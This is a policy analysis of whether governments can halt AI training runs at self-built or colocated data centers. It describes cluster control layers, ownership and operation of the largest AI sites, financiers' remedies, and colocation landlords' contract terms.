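# Government control over AI data centers that no cloud provider runs

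## What a cloud provider controls, and what is lost without one

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips developers use to train and run AI models. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), working together for weeks or months on one computation, called a training run. Some developers rent the chips from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, which owns the machines and runs the software that divides them among customers. Others install their own machines in a landlord's building or build their own site.

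Many proposals for regulating AI rely on cloud providers to enforce the rules. A government that judged a training run unlawful or too dangerous could tell the provider to suspend the developer's account. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button", would have cloud providers verify customers' identities before supplying computing power above a set threshold. A developer that runs its own machines has no such account to suspend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, rates account suspension as deployable today but describes computing on a developer's own premises as "entirely outside this mechanism's reach".

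### The layers of a training cluster

A training cluster is a set of computers linked closely enough to work on one problem together. It needs land, a building, electricity and a cooling system to remove the chips' heat. The electricity comes from a utility or from on-site generation (turbines, engines or batteries). Network lines connect the cluster to the outside world, and a much faster internal network lets the chips exchange results during training. The legal owner of the machines need not be the company that uses them.

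Two small computers inside a modern AI server are important for control, and both run firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware. The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own network connection, so an operator can monitor the server and control its start-up whatever the main operating system is doing. The data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, and it can determine which other machines and storage the server reaches. The management layer sits above the firmware and consists of the software and credentials that start, stop and allocate work across the cluster. The training job runs on top of these layers.

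Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU rental companies, describes how technicians bring a rack of 72 GPUs into service. They check the connectors and turn on the power, connect to every BMC over a separate management network, load matching firmware on all the components, install the operating system, join the rack to the cluster's fabric and run test jobs. Providers say this takes from nine hours to several days. Whoever controls a low layer can therefore stop everything above it, but cannot choose which jobs to stop. Cutting the power to a hall ends a training run along with every other job in the hall. Only control of the management layer allows ending one job while leaving the others running.

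Developers obtain these layers in five main ways. In a managed cloud, the provider owns the machines, runs the software that allocates them and can suspend a customer remotely. Bare-metal rental gives the developer whole physical machines with little or no provider software, though the provider keeps some management access. In colocation, the developer leases space, power, cooling and network access in someone else's building and supplies its own machines. With a powered shell, the developer leases a whole building or campus with its electricity supply and fits it out. At a self-built site, the developer directs construction and daily operation.

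Contracts vary, and a lender or leasing company may hold title to machines that a developer treats as its own. The usual division looks like this:

| Layer | Managed cloud | Bare-metal rental | Colocation | Powered shell | Self-built site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Developer |
| Building | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord; developer fits out the interior | Developer |
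| Electricity | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord to the building; developer inside it | Developer, from a utility or on-site generation |
| Cooling | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Usually developer | Developer |
| Network | Provider | Provider, partly shared with developer | Landlord gives access to outside lines; developer runs the rest | Developer | Developer |
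| Title to the machines | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider or developer, by contract | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Management layer | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Training job | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A developer that moves from managed cloud to bare-metal rental takes over the management layer, but a cloud company still owns every machine in the building. If the developer then moves to colocation, the cloud company also gives up ownership of the machines and any control it had kept over their firmware.

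### What an enforcer can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how governments could regulate AI through cloud providers. It compares providers to banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and block illicit payments. It gives providers four roles, which *Beyond Training* (2026) still uses as its starting point.

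As a *securer*, the provider guards the building, the hardware and the network so that nobody steals the model. As a *record keeper*, it stores who rented which machines and for how long, which it mostly collects already for billing. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and whether they use the machines as they declared. Large training runs are recognizable because they keep very many chips under steady load, with heavy traffic between them. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 workloads distinguished ten kinds of model architecture with 95% accuracy. They warn that the study's conditions were tidier than those in a commercial cloud, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

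The *enforcer* restricts access to computing. Before a run begins, it can refuse to supply computing above a certain scale until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. During a run, it can slow the customer's access, remove some of the machines, stop the workload or close the account. It can also fine the customer and report the violation. Heim and colleagues call revoking an account "highly feasible" and note that the practice is widespread. They consider cutting off a particular model impossible at present, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. A provider that runs the management layer can still end a single job, because it knows which machines the job occupies, but it cannot tell which model the job is producing.

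"Control" in this debate runs together four abilities that different parties can hold separately:

- to know what is running;
- to halt it remotely;
- to cut its physical supplies, meaning power, cooling and network lines;
- to keep it stopped, there and elsewhere.

An electricity utility has a version of the third and very little of the others. A managed-cloud provider has the first two, and also the third if it runs the building. It has only weak control over the fourth, because a customer who has kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) can resume training on someone else's machines.

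### The argument in premises

The case that self-built sites weaken government control then goes as follows.

Premise 1: A cloud provider can halt one customer's job quickly and selectively.

Premise 2: Self-built and colocated sites have no such party.

Premise 3: The remaining means of stopping a run are slower, cruder or legally uncertain.

Conclusion: A government's power to stop a training run is weaker at those sites.

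Premise 2 needs some care, because a self-built site also has a management layer, and whoever holds its credentials can halt a job as fast as a cloud provider could. But those people work for the developer, not for an independent company. Heim and colleagues count companies that compute only for themselves as "compute providers", so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They concede, however, that when developer and provider are the same entity, the two share an interest in false reports, which weakens verification and enforcement. To make up for the missing intermediary, they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator. How much the lack of an independent company matters depends on premise 3, and so on leases, utilities, permits and courts.

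*Beyond Training* also describes a broader objection, that highly capable models anyone can download make control through cloud providers partly obsolete because people can run them almost anywhere. This objection concerns the use of finished models, so it does not affect the question of halting a training run.

### How much a provider can really halt

Premise 1 seems the safest of the three. Microsoft's suspension of some services to a customer in 2025 supports part of it, although no government ordered the suspension and it did not involve a training run. On August 6 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25 Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to one unit within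 Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft had told the ministry of its decision to disable "specified" subscriptions, including their use of particular storage and AI services (quoted in Crouse 2025, *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*).

Microsoft made this selective cut seven weeks after the press report. Most of the delay was its review, which took about six weeks. According to *Guardian* reporting that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, the unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. An AI developer would have more trouble finding tens of thousands of available GPUs than the unit had finding storage, but it could move its checkpoints out in much the same way.

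The phrase "legally uncertain" in premise 3 also applies to government control through a cloud provider, at least for an American developer on American soil. A provider may suspend a customer under its own terms of service, but this does not establish that a government can make it do so. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the United States would need new legal authority before it could use providers to halt training runs. The rules then in preparation would have let the government order restrictions on foreign customers with a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity, but they did not cover risks from models developed in the United States. Those rules were based partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

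The most serious problem for premise 1 is that the leading developers often do not rent managed cloud. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which tested 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs), reports that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read-only access. The labs do this for security. On one cluster in the tests, a single key belonging to the provider opened every machine with full administrator rights, and anyone who stole that key would have had the same rights. Two of the four roles therefore conflict, because the access that would let a provider stop a run as enforcer could also let a thief copy the model. A developer that takes security seriously will try to remove that access.

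The rental companies describe the same preference. Lambda, an American neocloud, writes that its largest customers have chosen bare-metal servers, and that the largest AI organizations run their own clouds and want Lambda's hardware to fit into them. CoreWeave, another neocloud, sells two products with a managed scheduler and one without. *CoreWeave*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, also discusses customers that rent an entire data center from the company as bare metal. The title of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI includes the words "Bare Metal Environment".

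A bare-metal provider keeps some control over the machines it rents out. According to Heim and colleagues, the customer is responsible for all the software on these machines, while the provider keeps control of its own network. Newer designs give the provider more control. In its latest bare-metal product, Lambda keeps both the BMC, through which it controls how each server boots, and the DPU, which gives the server its network identity, boot disk and storage. Lambda can control all of these without touching the customer's operating system. A company in that position could presumably cut off a cluster's storage and network remotely and then refuse to let the machines restart.

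Not every provider keeps this much control. Nanos and colleagues explain that CoreWeave lets very large customers reach the BMCs of their own machines, though through a gateway that CoreWeave controls. A provider can also lose control of the DPU by accident. Nvidia ships it in a mode that trusts whoever administers the server. In a bare-metal rental that is usually the customer, who can then reach the DPU and even reinstall its software. In their security tests, Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine with this path open. They do not say whether the labs' read-only rule extends to the BMC and the DPU. If it does, the provider is left with control over only the cables, circuit breakers and doors.

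Even a provider with full control of the BMCs can stop only whole servers, not individual jobs. If one developer occupies the whole cluster, a shutdown affects no other customer, but it stops the developer's other work on those machines along with the training run, possibly including products in daily use. CoreWeave (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion, for "dedicated compute capacity" for both training models and delivering them to hundreds of millions of users. A government that wanted to stop only the training run would need the developer to separate it from the products, or at least to say which machines were running each.

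The provider's technicians give it a slower kind of leverage, because big clusters break constantly. Nanos and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on some 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Only 47 of those interruptions were planned, which leaves nearly eight unplanned stops a day. If the provider's staff stopped replacing failed parts, a run like that would steadily lose machines. A brief interruption achieves little, however, since Meta restarted the job each time and finished the model.

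Estimates of what governments can reach through data center operators tend to overlook these distinctions. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. It proposes those companies as possible enforcers of American rules abroad. But it counts a company as an operator if it either runs the facility or provides cloud services, and its list of presumed operators includes Equinix, a company best known for colocation. A colocation landlord can cut the power, but it has no account to suspend and no scheduler to log into. The 48% is therefore the share of investment in projects where Washington has an American company to address, and it gives little indication of what that company could switch off.

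Premise 1 is true of managed cloud but only partly true of bare-metal rental. A bare-metal provider can probably halt the whole cluster remotely if it has kept control of the BMCs and DPUs, but it cannot single out the training run without the developer's help. A developer that moves from managed cloud to its own site escapes a good deal of outside control over its work. Less is lost when a developer leaves a bare-metal cluster, because it has already taken over the management layer. The main loss is an independent owner who could refuse to switch the machines back on.

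## Who owns and who operates the largest AI sites

Premise 2 is that no independent company can remotely halt a developer's job at a self-built or colocated site. Checking this requires knowing who owns each site's land, building and machines, who runs the machines, and whose models they train. At the largest sites, several companies usually share these roles, and the site is often known by the name of a company that owns none of it.

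Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, the electricity that their computing equipment can draw. In November 2026 the three largest were New Carlisle in Indiana at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824 MW. Amazon built New Carlisle, owns the machines there and rents them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Because Amazon is a cloud provider, premise 2 does not apply to New Carlisle.

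### Colossus 1 and 2

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, opened the first Colossus in Memphis in 2024. According to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*, the company turned a closed Electrolux factory into a 300 MW data center in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and twice that by February 2025. In August 2026 Epoch AI (2026) estimated that Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and put its cost at $35.8 billion. It projected that a third building would bring Colossus 2 to about 1.5 gigawatts (GW) in February 2027.

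SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public later that year. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for that sale, describes owning its computing infrastructure as a way to train models faster and at lower cost, and reports that the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Premise 2 is true for that training run, because nobody outside SpaceX runs the machines. There is also little independence inside the company. Musk expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, enough to elect a majority of the board, and stock exchange rules do not require a company controlled this way to have a majority of independent directors.

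Ownership of the chips is more complicated than the prospectus summary suggests, because a company other than SpaceX probably holds title to a good part of them. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising about $20 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia processors for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. The investment firm Valor was behind this company. SpaceWar puts the payments under SpaceX's "Valor compute lease" at about $20.2 billion and notes that Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, sits on SpaceX's board. The company that owns the chips would be a poor substitute for an independent cloud provider, since its role is to collect rent and a SpaceX director runs the firm behind it.

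Much of Colossus now serves other developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. In June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to a later filing quoted in robonomics' *SpaceX*. The startup Reflection rents capacity at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in TechYes' *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026). Newly signed cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in revenue that SiliconANGLE (2026) reports for SpaceX's AI business in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX is a cloud provider to these customers, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes it as a rocket company that became a neocloud.

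Epoch AI's table lists SpaceX's AI unit as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. A government that wanted to stop an Anthropic training run there could therefore turn to SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic. How much SpaceX could do remotely depends on the access it has kept. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" but does not disclose in its prospectus summary who controls the management layer. If Anthropic rents the machines as bare metal, SpaceX may be unable to end individual jobs, but it could still shut down whole halls because it is in charge of the buildings and machines.

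Ending the contract is a slower way to stop a training run. After an initial three months, either side may end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also says the arrangement lets it reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. Many training runs would finish within the 90 days, but a provider facing a stop order would presumably comply before disputing the notice period.

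The provider relationship can also end when a provider buys its customer. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and took an option to buy the company. SiliconANGLE reports that SpaceX has since agreed to buy it for $60 billion. Once such a deal closes, the customer and the provider are one company, so the outside party that premise 2 refers to no longer exists, even though the machines have not moved.

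### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced Stargate in January 2025 with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The partners said they planned to invest $500 billion in American data centers. Abilene was the first site, and many people assume OpenAI owns it.

OpenAI does not own the land, the buildings or the chips. The land belongs to Lancium, a Texas company that prepares large sites with grid connections. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the buildings and owns them through a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and rent the computing power to OpenAI.

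Oracle is therefore an intermediary between OpenAI and the machines at Abilene, much as Amazon is for Anthropic at New Carlisle. It is an established cloud provider with its own staff and legal department, and a government can approach it separately from OpenAI. If OpenAI has negotiated for control of the management layer, Oracle may have kept only the power to shut down servers and decline to restart them. Even that would give Oracle much more control than any outsider has over SpaceX's own training run at Colossus 2. Abilene is not a self-built site, so it does not count against premise 2.

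Lancium and the building's owners have less control over Oracle's machines. They could interfere with power, cooling or access to the building, but they have no reason to hold a password to the machines.

### OpenAI's retreat from building its own sites

Stargate was originally meant to give OpenAI its own sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the three partners planned to own 20 data centers together but argued for months over who would have ultimate control of them. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had effectively abandoned the joint venture in favor of separate deals with Oracle and others, and was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

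OpenAI also pulled back abroad. It put a British project on hold, citing regulation and energy costs, though the British AI minister blamed OpenAI's financing. At Narvik in Norway, Microsoft took over the lease that OpenAI had planned to take from the developer Nscale, and OpenAI will rent capacity from Microsoft instead. This moved the site toward the arrangement that regulators would prefer, because it now involves a large cloud provider rather than only a smaller developer and its tenant.

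OpenAI gave up owning data centers, which costs a great deal of money up front, but it did not give up running the machines inside them. The Texas site in Milam County is an example of this split between ownership and operation. OpenAI's move away from ownership therefore does not seem to mean that the problem of developer-run sites is shrinking.

According to Tom's Hardware, the partners agreed as a compromise that SoftBank would own and develop the data center there, while OpenAI would design it and operate it on a long lease. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, which began as a builder of solar farms, is developing the site. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 1.2 GW lease and said that it and SoftBank were investing a total of $1 billion in SB Energy. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which advised SoftBank, writes that the model combines OpenAI's data center design with SB Energy's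 construction and energy supply, and that SB Energy will "build and operate" the site.

SB Energy and OpenAI are both described as operating the Milam County site, probably because they operate different layers of it. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing, lists SB Energy's responsibility as everything "through the rack", with customers providing the servers and semiconductors. If so, SB Energy runs the electrical and cooling equipment, and OpenAI runs the computers. A report that SB Energy "operates" the site would then be correct, even though SB Energy could not log in and stop a computing job.

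SB Energy planned the project before it had a tenant. The Real Deal's *SB Energy’s $3B data center bet wants tenants for tax breaks* (June 2025) reported that the company intended to build a $3 billion data center outside Rosebud, in Milam County. The county had approved a reinvestment zone but would not discuss a tax abatement until SB Energy had signed a tenant. SB Energy now lists the site as under construction, at about 750 MW. That is well below the 1.2 GW in the lease announcement, perhaps because the larger figure includes cooling and other overhead, though overhead alone would not usually explain such a large gap.

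Unusually for a tenant, OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. Besides its investment, it received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for becoming the main tenant in Milam County. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* puts their value at $5.5 billion in June 2026 and reports that SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's rent. Heim and colleagues worried about enforcement where the developer and the provider are the same entity. OpenAI and SB Energy are separate companies, but SB Energy has much the same reason to take OpenAI's side, because OpenAI is both its largest tenant and a shareholder.

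### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest commitment is in Pike County, Ohio, beside a former uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease covering about 8 GW of IT power, nearly three times the current combined capacity of New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. The often-quoted figure of 10 GW covers the whole campus, including cooling and other overhead. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. OpenAI expects to use the capacity to train frontier models and run its products.

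As in Texas, SB Energy "will build, own, and operate the data center". It is less clear who will own and run the chips. Before the parties signed, Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI would control the equipment under the lease. This fits SB Energy's usual practice of leaving the servers to its customers, as well as Nvidia's announcement with SB Energy (2026), in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks of OpenAI *deploying* the computing equipment. None of these announcements names the legal owner of the chips. OpenAI could buy them, lease them from Nvidia, or use a financing vehicle as xAI did.

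Most probably, therefore, OpenAI holds the credentials, SB Energy runs the building, and a third party may own some or all of the machines. This is close to what section 1 calls colocation, on the scale of a whole campus. If so, premise 2 will be true of the Ohio site for the life of the lease, even though OpenAI will own neither the land nor the building.

Nvidia has a larger role here than chip suppliers usually do. It will be the only supplier of computing equipment, and it is working with OpenAI on the design, testing and commissioning of the data center. OpenAI mentions "software-level workload management" among the lessons that the two companies plan to publish. Nvidia will thus know the system very well, but neither company has announced that Nvidia will keep a working login to it once the cluster is set up.

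#### The land

Sources differ on who owns the land under the Portsmouth campus. Reports often place it on federal land, which would make the United States government OpenAI's landlord. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described a data center "on leased land" at the department's Portsmouth site. But in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to the federal permitting council seeking help with permits, SB Energy put the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the site and referred to this land as its own. In a later announcement, OpenAI described the project as spread across private land and cleaned-up land that the department controls.

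A government that owns the land under a data center can write conditions into the lease, while on private land it has only its general legal powers. Going by the permitting notice, most or all of the data center buildings will stand on SB Energy's land. The government seems to have a firmer stake in the power supply. SB Energy's share prospectus, quoted in Latitude Media (2026), disclaims ownership of the gas-fired plant that is to supply the campus. A SoftBank affiliate is developing the plant, and according to Latitude Media the United States government will own it.

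#### What Nvidia guarantees

Lenders would hesitate to finance a campus of this size on OpenAI's promise to pay rent alone, so Nvidia has added a guarantee. It covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia has an option on the remaining 3.75 GW. According to an update to Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI’s Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee*, which cites Nvidia's disclosure to securities regulators, the support includes "residual value guarantees" and total payments are capped at $105 billion.

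A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover the difference if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describes how Nvidia's guarantee reportedly works. If OpenAI drops the lease, SB Energy can look for another tenant. If it finds none and has to sell the site, Nvidia pays the shortfall, up to a cap.

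None of this lets Nvidia halt a job, but it gives Nvidia a strong reason to want the site occupied, because an empty campus could cost it up to $105 billion. A government that closed the site permanently would impose a loss on Nvidia, which makes the chips, and possibly on SB Energy's shareholders, who include Nvidia and OpenAI.

The Ohio campus does not exist yet. SB Energy had no data center in operation when it filed its prospectus, and Quartr's summary lists the Ohio capacity as contracted but not under construction. In a term sheet dated November 18, 2026, Pike County (2026) describes up to 17 buildings with OpenAI as the tenant and invites public comment before any definitive agreement with SB Energy. A government therefore still has time to ask for an independent party with remote access at the Ohio campus, or for a physical switch it can reach.

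### Meta's Hyperion and Anthropic's own sites

Meta operates its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one of the world's largest AI sites, but owns only 20% of the land and buildings. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the other 80% through a joint venture set up with Meta in October 2025. The venture's property includes the long-lived power and cooling equipment. Meta leases the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend, and has given the venture a residual value guarantee. Because Meta manages the property and owns the machines inside, the funds' majority stake makes practically no difference to who can stop a training run there.

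Anthropic is moving partway in the same direction. It rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York that the neocloud Fluidstack would build to Anthropic's requirements. According to Washinmura, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a further $35 billion of capacity for Anthropic using Broadcom's chips. Fluidstack's involvement leaves open who could halt a job at the Texas and New York sites. If its staff only install and repair machines that Anthropic controls, Fluidstack is closer to a contractor than to a cloud provider.

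Google has also long trained its models in its own data centers. Epoch AI's table lists a Google site at Papillion as the largest AI data center in August 2024, just before Colossus 1 overtook it. Google is a cloud provider to other companies, but for its own models it is both the enforcer and the developer. Companies were thus building their own sites before the current argument about them began, and the owners include some of the most established firms in the industry.

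### What lenders and title holders can do

Several of these sites have an owner on paper who is not the operator: the Valor vehicle at Colossus 2, the Blue Owl venture at Hyperion, and perhaps a leasing company in Ohio. Such an owner might seem to be the outside party that these sites otherwise lack, because someone who owns a machine can normally decide whether it runs.

A financier that leases machines to a developer largely gives up the right to control how they are used. The lease entitles the developer to use them undisturbed as long as it pays its rent and keeps its other promises. Lenders impose conditions, called covenants, but these mostly protect repayment of the loan. For example, SpaceX's prospectus mentions covenants in its credit agreements that restrict dividends, but covenants of that kind give a bank no say over which model SpaceX trains next.

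If a borrower or lessee defaults, usually by missing a payment or breaking a covenant, American law gives financiers fairly strong remedies. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted with small variations, a lender with a security interest in equipment may take possession of it after default and sell it, or disable it in place. A company that leases out equipment has similar rights. Either may act without a court order, but only if it can avoid a breach of the peace, so in practice a financier has to go to court if a guard refuses to open the gate.

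The right to disable equipment in place is the closest any financier comes to a cloud provider's power. Some car lenders do this remotely, using a device that prevents the engine from starting after a missed payment. A data center lender could similarly disable servers if it had access to their BMCs. None of the deals described here is known to include such access, and a security-conscious developer would resist it for the same reason it resists a cloud provider's login. Without it, the lender has to send people into the building or persuade the developer's staff to help.

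Building owners and their lenders are even further from controlling the servers. A lender that forecloses on a data center becomes the landlord, but tenants this large usually get a promise beforehand that a new owner will let them stay as long as they keep paying, so the servers can keep running when the building changes hands. If the developer files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay blocks most attempts at repossession until the court allows them, and the court may well prefer to keep the machines earning money.

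A government could try to use a lender's rights indirectly. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law, so a developer that defied a stop order might put itself in default. But the lender would decide whether to act on the default, and it would probably negotiate first. The lender wants to recover its money from chips that lose value every month and earn nothing while idle, so after repossessing them it would look for a new customer as quickly as possible. Repossession might therefore suit a government that objects to one developer, but not a government that wants the computing to stop.

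### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is true of fewer sites than the usual examples suggest. Oracle is the provider at Abilene, Amazon is the provider at New Carlisle, and SpaceX is now Anthropic's provider at Colossus 1. The premise does hold for SpaceX's own work at Colossus 2, for Hyperion, and very probably for OpenAI's sites in Milam County and Ohio once they open. Ownership is a poor guide to which group a site belongs in. OpenAI will probably control the machines at both of its SB Energy sites without owning either site, while SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and has let Anthropic use it.

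The share of AI computing outside managed cloud is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, but it classifies them by owner and user, not by who controls the management layer. A rough calculation is possible for the three largest sites. Robonomics estimates that Anthropic and Google together rent around 40% of the GPUs at Colossus 2. If SpaceX uses the other 60%, its own use is a little under 600 MW, about a fifth of the three sites' combined 2,800 MW. The true figure is somewhat lower because this calculation leaves out Reflection. The share outside managed cloud is probably higher across the industry, since Google and Meta train on their own machines and neither has a site among these three.

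That fifth is the current figure. If SB Energy finishes the Ohio campus as planned, one developer-run site will have more computing capacity than the three largest sites of 2026 combined, and the premise will fit the largest sites much better than it does now.

The table shows who owns and who operates each site. An "outside party" is a company, other than the model's developer, that could halt work remotely through the machines themselves. The term excludes landlords and utilities, which can halt work only by cutting off supplies.

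| Site | Land | Building | Machines | Who runs the machines | Main users | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX; Anthropic's share of control undisclosed | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX and, reportedly, a Valor leasing vehicle | SpaceX; tenants' share of control undisclosed | SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Reflection | SpaceX for its tenants; none for SpaceX's own runs |
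| Stargate Abilene | Lancium | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Oracle | Oracle; OpenAI's share of control undisclosed | OpenAI | Oracle, at least for whole servers |
| Milam County (under construction) | Probably SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI or a leasing company | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |
| Ohio campus (planned) | SB Energy, with some Energy Department land | SB Energy | Undisclosed | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |
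| Hyperion (under construction) | Blue Owl and Meta venture | Blue Owl and Meta venture | Meta | Meta | Meta | None |

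## What a colocation landlord can do to a tenant

When a developer runs its own machines in someone else's building, as OpenAI plans to do in Texas and Ohio, the landlord is the independent company closest to the machines. The landlord has no password to them, but its staff can cut the power at the breakers, unplug the outside lines and lock the door. The leases for the giant AI campuses are private, but the standard terms of ordinary colocation companies are easier to find and give a fair idea of when a landlord may do these things.

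### Cages, halls and shells

Equinix reported 280 data centers in 36 countries and more than 10,500 customers in its annual report for 2025. Its basic product is retail space, which is a locked steel cabinet for a small tenant or a private cage for a larger one. A cage is an area with steel mesh walls and its own locking door. Equinix sizes the cage by the amount of power the tenant buys and bills monthly for space and power. It also charges for cross-connects, cables that link a tenant to another customer in the same building, such as a telecommunications carrier. Its "Smart Hands" technicians install and repair a tenant's equipment on request, at any hour.

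No customer accounts for as much as a tenth of Equinix's revenue, so Equinix could afford to lose any one of them. SB Energy would find it much harder to lose OpenAI, its largest tenant.

Equinix also builds wholesale halls, called xScale, for the largest cloud companies. Equinix (2026) reported adding 23,250 retail cabinets and a little over 90 MW of xScale capacity in 2025, and said that AI work drove about 60% of its largest deals in the fourth quarter. 90 MW is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

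Digital Realty (2026) calls itself the largest global provider of data centers that are neutral between clouds and network carriers. According to edgar.tools' summary of its filings, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc*, the company leases anything from one cabinet to several megawatts. It also offers a powered shell for customized builds, which it calls a "Powered Base Building." Digital Realty reports deals of up to one megawatt separately, and Converge Digest quotes its chief executive as saying that leasing in that category hit a record in 2025. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about seven racks, or 500 GPUs, which is plenty for running a finished model but far too few for training a leading one.

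A developer training a large model would therefore need either a wholesale hall or a powered shell. The landlord's electrical equipment usually reaches the racks in a wholesale hall, while in a powered shell the landlord's control may end at the building's power supply. SB Energy's planned sites are closer to a wholesale hall, if its responsibility does extend "through the rack".

### When the landlord may act

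Equinix's contract for American state and local governments and schools gives the tenant a license to use the space and expressly rules out a lease. A lease would give the tenant a right to possess the premises, and in many states the landlord would have to go through a court to evict it. A licensee has less protection, so Equinix can more easily act against it before a dispute is settled.

The table lists the main grounds on which Equinix may act. The sanctions row comes from the global terms, on a 2020 form, that Equinix signed with Transport for London. The row on illegal or harmful use comes from Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024).

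| Ground | What Equinix may do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | Suspend space and services, bar entry, refuse to release the equipment | 10 days after notice |
| Two late payments within six months | The same | At once |
| Threat to safety, or electrical or mechanical interference with the building or other tenants | Take reasonable steps, including suspension | One hour after contacting the tenant |
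| No response to such a threat, or more than three in a year | Terminate | After five days without a response; at once for repeated cases |
| Other serious breach of contract | Terminate | 30 days after notice, or up to 60 if the tenant is working on a remedy |
| Insolvency | Terminate | At once |
| Breach of sanctions law | Terminate | At once |
| Illegal or harmful use | Suspend or terminate | No period given |

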